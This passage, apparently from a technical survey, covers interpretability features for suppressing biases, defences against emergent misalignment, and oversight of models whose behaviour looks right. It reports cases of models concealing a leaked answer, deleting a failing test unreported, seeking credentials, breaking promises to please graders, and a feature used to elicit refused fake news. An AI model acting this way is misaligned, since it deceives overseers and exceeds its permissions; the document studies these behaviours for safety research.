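Ablating the directions after training gave the fewest misaligned answers, but it damaged the narrow skill and made the model refuse 65 of 800 general questions. Ablating them during training preserved the skill but left about half of the misalignment.

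In another experiment, ablation during fine-tuning had little effect. Fine-tuning on financial posts, 70% of them right-leaning, raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With ablation during fine-tuning, the probability still rose to 0.459, compared with 0.416 for ablation afterwards and 0.397 for GRASP.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a much larger advantage for removing features during training. Setting four SAE features to zero in a finished model left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes this to other features making up for the missing ones in the finished model. But if the behaviour did not depend on these four features, the extra training may have removed it for some other reason.

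*Preventative steering* (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the stream during fine-tuning, whereas ablation removes it. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model to learn to produce it.

Some defences need no directions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five methods, including preventative steering. The best method overall was mixing ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data, choosing those that an aligned model and a misaligned model predicted most differently.

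### Suppressing format bias in a reward model

A model can also pick up an unwanted signal from the scores it receives in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, a *reward model* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is a network trained on people's preferences, so it can learn to reward long, confident or well-formatted answers even when they are wrong.

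Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the result of such training. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x, y)$ is its reward, the ideal trained model has

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, an undeserved bonus of 0.2 for bullet points multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer over an equally good plain one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A small bias in the reward can therefore become a large one in the trained model.

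In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) proposed a way to suppress such a bias without retraining the reward model. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and then strip the formatting without changing the wording. This gave 500 pairs of answers that differ only in format.

For each SAE feature $j$, they average its activation over the tokens of an answer and subtract the plain version's average from the formatted version's. A good candidate has a large difference that is similar from pair to pair. If $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ its spread, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features, the score is

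$$s_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \varepsilon}$$

with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. A feature with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.8 scores about 1.

Sun and colleagues set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model processes an answer. Unlike SHIFT, this edit replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE error is lost. They edited only the first ten layers because the SAEs came from the underlying language model and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in those layers.

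The chosen features respond to formatting, but their automatic labels often don't reflect this. One is active on the asterisks that mark bold text, although its label describes sections that highlight key features of items. An inspector who trusted that label would probably have kept the feature.

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a right answer higher than a wrong one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

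| Comparison | Unedited | SteerRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the right answer has the better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: the wrong answer has the better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |
| Overall | 69.5% | 69.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, though accuracy on easy comparisons fell, as expected when a shortcut is removed. The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons, which measures reliance on style, shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. About 70% of the gap remained, and some of that may come from differences in style other than Markdown.

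Sun and colleagues also tried an edit without SAEs, subtracting the average difference between activations on formatted and plain answers. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing, and they concluded that the SAE is necessary. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because their baseline subtracts the same vector from every answer, even one with no formatting. Affine concept editing, which worked well on hiring decisions, would be a fairer test.

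Reusing the features on other reward models was riskier. Applying features chosen on Skywork to Tulu raised Tulu's hard score from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its easy score from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy by 6.5 points.

### Flattery and demographic cues

SteerRM tests politeness, which is the closest it comes to testing flattery. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The test had only 200 pairs, so the initial drop amounts to nine of them.

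Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, deal with flattery directly, along with length, confidence and other attributes named in advance. They edit only the final weights $w$ that turn the reward model's last activation into a score. An SAE-like network, trained with labelled differences and controlled rewrites, produces a number for how flattering an answer is. Liu and colleagues then find the direction $C$ in which the activations vary with that number, and reduce the weights along it:

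$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the score ignore that direction completely. In practice, they choose the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a limit.

They trained two small language models with an original and an edited reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results. Lower flattery scores are better:

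| Model | Flattery before training | After training, original reward | After training, edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The quality of the answers stayed the same or improved slightly. The edited reward model combined corrections for several attributes, so this result may not be due to the flattery edit alone.

The SAE-like network was useful for detecting attributes but not for removing them. When Liu and colleagues edited along the network's own feature directions, accuracy on three bias benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points when they edited along $C$. A feature that reliably detects a bias may therefore work poorly for removing it.

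Both methods start from a bias that someone has named. Bhalla and colleagues instead search the preference data before training, looking for groups of SAE features that are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. On an open dataset called Dolci, the differences they found accounted for about 90% of the variation in how those groups changed after training. The search also revealed that the data rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests and agreement with users' speculative physics. The developer can then subtract an unwanted concept's score $s(x, y)$ from the reward:

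$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,s(x, y)$$

Neither SteerRM nor BiasReducer tests demographic cues. SteerRM's procedure would extend easily to these cues, using pairs of answers that differ only in a name or the writer's dialect. Reward models are a sensible place to look for demographic bias, because post-training greatly increased the race and gender effects that Wang and colleagues measured in hiring.

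### When the model learns the signal another way

The main risk of ablating features during training is that the model learns the unwanted signal through other features. Suppose first names in the toy biographies carry gender along a second direction that is just as strong as the first. After the first direction is ablated, the model can learn to use the second in the same way, and the male nurse scores −3 again.

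Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and compared its SAE features with those of the original model. They kept a feature as a cause of misalignment if pushing it one way made the original model misbehave and pushing it the other way repaired the fine-tuned model.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on 20 of these features in layer 20. If $f_k$ is a feature's activation and $f_k^{\text{base}}$ is its value in the original model on the same text, the penalty for features that increase with misalignment is

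$$L_{\text{block}} = \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; f_k - f_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

averaged over tokens, with the sign reversed for features that decrease. A feature that rises from 1 to 3 adds 4 to the penalty, while one that falls to 0.5 adds nothing. The features therefore stay available at their original strength, which ablation would not allow.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A strong penalty lowered this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction with almost no added incoherence. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for bad advice in other fields and for insecure code, cutting misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects. Penalising random features had no such effect.

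These results are for one pass over the data. With further passes, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. One model reached about 32% after two passes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested where it came from:

- They froze every layer after layer 20, and misalignment still returned, so later layers were not needed to get around the penalty.
- They replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's at each generated token. Misalignment fell to zero, so the signal was already present at that layer.
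- They repeated their feature search on the relapsed model and found other features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

The model had apparently learned to carry the signal through features outside the original 20. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar relapse when they blocked a direction found with labelled examples. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two, while the rate of vulnerable code rose from 78.8% to 93.6%. The early success may have been partly because the model had not yet learned much.

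A developer who watches only the ablated or penalised features could miss such a relapse, because those features can stay inactive while others produce the behaviour. It is safer to test behaviour at several points in training and to continue past the planned stopping point. The developer can also repeat the feature search on the fine-tuned model. If restoring the original activations at one layer removes the behaviour, the replacement features must be at or before that layer.

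The behavioural tests also need prompts that resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that, after further training on harmless data or after prompts that had made the bad behaviour seem acceptable, seemed cured when asked simple questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The misbehaviour returned when the questions included cues from the original training data. For a hiring model, this would mean testing matched résumés in the same format, and with the same kind of instructions, as the fine-tuning examples.

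## Using features to oversee models whose behaviour looks right

Anyone who edits the biography classifier can check the result on male nurses and female professors. No such check is possible for many tasks, because people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. For example, a reviewer may miss a subtle security hole in a long program. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging AI outputs well when people find them hard to assess.

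Most proposed solutions give the reviewer more information for judging a model's output. Two models can debate which of their outputs is better, or a model can split its work into steps that a person can verify. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks (2024) instead proposed examining how the model produced the output, and presented the gender edit as a small first example.

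### Why outputs may not be enough

Developers train models to get high scores and hope that the highest-scoring models are good ones. But scores usually measure what people approve of, and a model can get approval without doing what people want. Marks describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and is scored on whether the diamond still appears on camera. The system could get a perfect score by tampering with the camera while someone steals the diamond. Another example is a model that writes secure code when it predicts a close review and inserts backdoors when it doesn't.

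These cases were hypothetical in 2024, but Marks estimated a 5% to 10% chance of existential risk from models like the vault guard.

Suppose that an overseer has one good model and one bad one and does not know which is which. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a particular model is the bad one:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{good})}$$

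If both models give the same outputs on every input the overseer can test, the fraction is always 1, so testing cannot change the odds, but evidence from the models' activations still can change them. If a feature is active in 60% of bad models and 5% of good ones, finding it active multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 12. Marks calls this approach *cognition-based oversight*, which means judging a model by whether it reaches its outputs in the intended way.

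### Behaviourally identical classifiers

To make the problem concrete, Marks restricts it to classifiers, whose outputs are easy to compare. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are *behaviourally identical* on a set of inputs $A$ if

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } A$$

One of them performs the intended task, and the other performs a different task that has the same answers on $A$. The overseer gets a description of the intended task, examples from $A$ and access to both classifiers' activations, and has to work out which classifier is more accurate on the full range of inputs. General text, such as the language model's own training data, is also fair to use. The problem has a hard and a relaxed form:

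| Form | Task inputs outside $A$ | In the biography task |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | Only male professors and female nurses |
| Relaxed | Available, but without labels | Also male nurses and female professors, with their professions withheld |

In the relaxed form, the overseer can look for a biography on which the classifiers disagree. A disagreement proves that they work differently, but it doesn't show which one is right. A person could read the biography and supply the missing label, but the relaxed form is meant for tasks where nobody can do that.

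The gender experiment is a simple case of the hard form. A gender classifier and a profession classifier give identical answers on the ambiguous set, but people who read the most influential features could see that most were irrelevant to profession. The experiment had only one classifier to judge, which Marks thinks made it harder than judging a pair, because there was no good classifier for comparison.

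Given a pair of classifiers, Marks would list the influential features of each and choose the classifier with fewer suspicious ones. Counting features could mislead, because an SAE may split one concept into many features. Suppose that in one layer, classifier A has ten pronoun features with an effect of 0.1 each and profession features with a total effect of 9. Classifier B has one gender feature with an effect of 5 and profession features with a total effect of 5. B has fewer suspicious features, but gender accounts for half of its total effect and only a tenth of A's. Comparing the suspicious features' share of the total effect within a layer would avoid this mistake.

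One commenter suggested automating part of the work by training several probes on the features and pushing each to rely on different information. This might produce one probe for gender and another for profession. The hard form provides no labels for choosing between them, so a person would probably still have to read the features.

### Objections and replies

Another commenter objected to calling this scalable oversight. Researchers normally use the term for judging what a model did in a particular case, not for working out whether it would misbehave in some other case. A term that covered both would cover nearly all of AI safety.

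When the vault guard tampers with the camera, its action is bad and the overseer fails to notice. The biography classifier makes errors only on biographies outside the ambiguous set, so even a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong with its answers on that set.

Marks largely agreed and reworded the post, but kept the title. He defended his position by describing two applications that count as oversight even in the narrower sense. Developers could use the method to build better detectors for particular kinds of bad output, such as tampering. They could also use suspicious features to decide which cases to examine closely. For example, if features related to one camera are active at an odd moment, a reviewer can look for tampering with that camera. The second application is less demanding because the feature only has to lead the reviewer to evidence that people can check by ordinary means.

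The commenter who objected to reading features on general text thought the experiment was closer to the relaxed form than the hard one, because that text includes male nurses. Marks considered the text unnecessary but admitted that the ambiguous set alone could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse. Although he thought such a feature far-fetched, he expected similar alternatives to be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

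The rules of the hard form always allow general text, but it may help less on harder tasks. General text includes many examples of male nurses, but few statements that experts wrongly believe and that someone has already identified as false. It may therefore help the inspector least on the tasks where people most need that help.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* raises a different challenge. It argues that evidence of a model's bad intentions has to rest at least partly on behaviour. Internal reasoning that looks malign could be enough if it also predicts what the model does. The figures of 60% and 5% in the Bayesian example would most obviously come from models whose faults are already known from their behaviour or training. To apply them to a model whose behaviour shows no faults, an overseer has to assume that the feature means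 the same thing in that model.

### When the features are as hard to judge as the model

Marks himself had a more serious doubt. Suppose the task is to label factual statements as true or false. The good classifier gives the best guess of a model with more knowledge than any person, while the bad one gives the best guess of a smart person. Both would label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but their labels may differ on whether any input could make a complicated program do something harmful. Getting a model to report its own best guess in such cases is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

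Marks expected the ranking of features to go mostly well on this task and the judging of features to fail completely. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if statement $x$ is true, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if a smart person would believe it. On every statement whose truth people can reliably judge,

$$t(x) = h(x)$$

A feature for "true" and a feature for "what smart people believe" would therefore be active on the same statements, and they would probably promote similar words. An overseer who reads only those statements and words would give both features the same description, and so would still be unable to tell the two classifiers apart.

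A commenter replied that it would be suspicious if the classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. This clue would help if the model works out human opinion from parts, one of which represents the person, but not if it learned human opinion from text as a single concept.

One of two ways forward that Marks suggested is to understand features by their role in circuits. The feature for "what smart people believe" might depend on earlier features for textbooks or common misconceptions, while the feature for "true" depends on the facts themselves. The links between features, which the gender edit did not use, would then matter. Marks hoped that the catalogue of automatically discovered circuits would help, but left open whether knowing all the circuits that contain a feature makes that feature easier to understand.

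More elaborate investigation has not yet produced clearly better explanations. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test hypotheses about SAE features, steer the model and revise its explanations. Its scores only matched those of Delphi, a standard tool that writes explanations from example passages. Human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both. The scoring may be partly responsible, since it mainly tests whether an explanation predicts where a feature is active. On statements people can judge, the explanations "true" and "what smart people believe" would predict this equally well, so the correct one would not score higher.

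The other way forward is to choose tasks on which the bad features are easy to recognise. Marks favours the example of the diamond in the vault. A classifier that predicts what the camera will show has to rely on features about the camera for every input, while one that predicts whether the diamond is really there does not. The inspector then only needs to find out whether the classifier's answer depended on the camera features, and indirect effects measure this kind of dependence. Marks thinks solving this problem would be almost as valuable as solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and would doubt that interpretability is useful if it could not solve this one.

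Even this task is not clear-cut, because a working camera is good evidence of where the diamond is, and a good classifier would probably use it too. Relying on the camera becomes suspicious on inputs where other information shows that someone has covered the lens, but the hard form leaves those inputs out.

### Features in audits of real models

AI developers have mostly used features for the less demanding task of suggesting where to look. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents for auditing models. One could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used those tools to form the hypothesis that a test model recommended bottled water too often, then tested that hypothesis. Another agent relied on hundreds of parallel conversations and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted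 in test models.

According to *When AI Snitches*, a summary of the work by the software company Maxim AI, the investigating agent succeeded only when it had interpretability tools or semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning. If either was enough, features were useful but not necessary. The agent also found a "misinformation" feature in Claude Opus 4 and used it to make the model write fake news articles it would otherwise have refused to write.

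Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools more systematically. Interpretability tools could help, but the auditing agent did best with tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs, especially those that had other models write a wide variety of prompts. The behaviours were easier to find when researchers had implanted them with synthetic documents than with demonstrations, so success on one type of test model may not carry over to another.

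The most detailed account of SAE features in an audit is in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used it to monitor reinforcement learning:

1. Choose concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Use contrasting pairs of texts to find the features for each concept.
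2. Sample transcripts from training and record each feature's highest activation in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a fictional character's deception.
5. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

The fourth step is necessary because the threshold flags many harmless transcripts. If 20 features were independent, $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one. The list of concepts limits the search to problems that someone has named, although the researchers added other features they noticed while reading individual cases.

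In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active when the model emptied files instead of deleting them, because a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool. A reviewer could see both actions in the transcripts without an SAE, but the features helped find those transcripts among a much larger number.

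Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found, but never trained the model directly on feature activations. Doing so could have led the model to carry the same signal through other features, as the penalised model in the previous section did.

### What the features revealed and what they missed

Features can add information that a transcript leaves out, as in one case involving an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval around the number to avoid suspicion.

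The search alone does not show whether the model meant to find the answer. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then concealed it deliberately. The evidence that it found the answer by accident is weaker, because an SAE can lack a feature for the relevant concept. The concealment was clear even without the SAE, since the model had written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

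Another case shows that an SAE may lack a relevant feature. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file without reporting it. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active at that point, but no SAE feature indicated that the model was representing a grader. A different tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens.

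Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. The tool that describes activations can invent details, and nobody tested whether the representation of a grader affected the model's behaviour. The gap still matters for Marks's proposal, because an inspector would need to find the concept of "what the grader wants" in a model that seeks approval.

Features for bad behaviour also had complicated effects. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Moderately amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less, because it refused more often. Suppressing the feature also made it search less, because it pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals.

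Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. This would be a problem for an edit like SHIFT, because an inspector would probably choose to ablate a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", and that could also remove part of what makes the model refuse. Ablating a pronoun feature in the biography classifier doesn't carry this risk.

The features did not explain much about where the bad behaviour came from, either. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and changes in behaviour were hard to attribute to them. Sometimes a simple search of the training data for key phrases or commands found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

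### A behavioural test of reward-seeking

Researchers can sometimes tell apart two models that behave identically by creating a situation in which they should differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for *reward-seeking*, the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

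Stating a conflict between them in the prompt is unreliable, because models may recognise it as a test. Some said they would side with users because graders would reward that answer. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what each party wanted. They trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a behaviour $f$ and the developer preferred the opposite, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$, the measure is

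$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer does not}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A positive result means the grader's preference has more influence than the developer's. The documents have to describe both parties, because if they described only the grader, a model that follows the developer's preference might infer that the developer agreed with the grader.

They first tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party from neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been the least effective.

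They then tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Odds ratio |
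|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. A separate check used a version of gpt-oss-120b, supplied by Redwood Research, that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

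This test avoids Marks's pessimistic assumption rather than solving the problem under it, because the researchers know what each party is supposed to want and can create cases with known answers. However, fine-tuning on the documents may change more than the intended beliefs, and a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. The evidence of growth during training also comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks.

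### What features add to behavioural tests

The two approaches answer different questions:

| | Test with changed beliefs | Monitoring with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Permission to fine-tune the model, and the names of the parties whose wishes may conflict | Access to activations, a trained SAE and usually a list of concepts |
| Result | How strongly each party influences the model on one type of task | Particular transcripts and moments to examine |
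| Possible reason for finding nothing | The documents did not change what the model acts on | The SAE has no feature for the concept |

The behavioural test can show that a model tends to follow its grader, but it cannot identify which of a million ordinary answers resulted from that tendency. Features can point to individual answers, and can sometimes suggest when a problem began, as with the leaked database record. No one has yet shown that features can distinguish a model that does what people want from one that does what people approve of when the two behave alike.

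The best evidence from model internals about grader awareness came from other tools. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes and found that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds that grader awareness was lower in deployment than in training.

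These results concern reasoning that the model never wrote down, which behavioural tests miss. But a probe for grader awareness, like a probe for gender, requires someone to think of the concept first. SAEs are meant to avoid this, yet none of these audits gives a clear example of an important concept that nobody had named in advance and that other methods could not have found.

Tools that read activations may add little to the transcript for predicting a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from language models and changed parts of the prompts to find out what had caused it. Agents then predicted the results of these experiments, and those with activation-reading tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. The tools could still help with models that hide their reasons, which are the models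 that cognition-based oversight is meant for.

The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different parties would be a harder test of SHIFT than the biographies. The models should behave much alike on tasks where the grader, the users and the company all want the same thing. An inspector could try to tell the models apart using only their features on those tasks, and the researchers, who know which model is which, could check the answers. This would be a version of the hard problem where the suspicious feature represents "what the grader wants" instead of "she".
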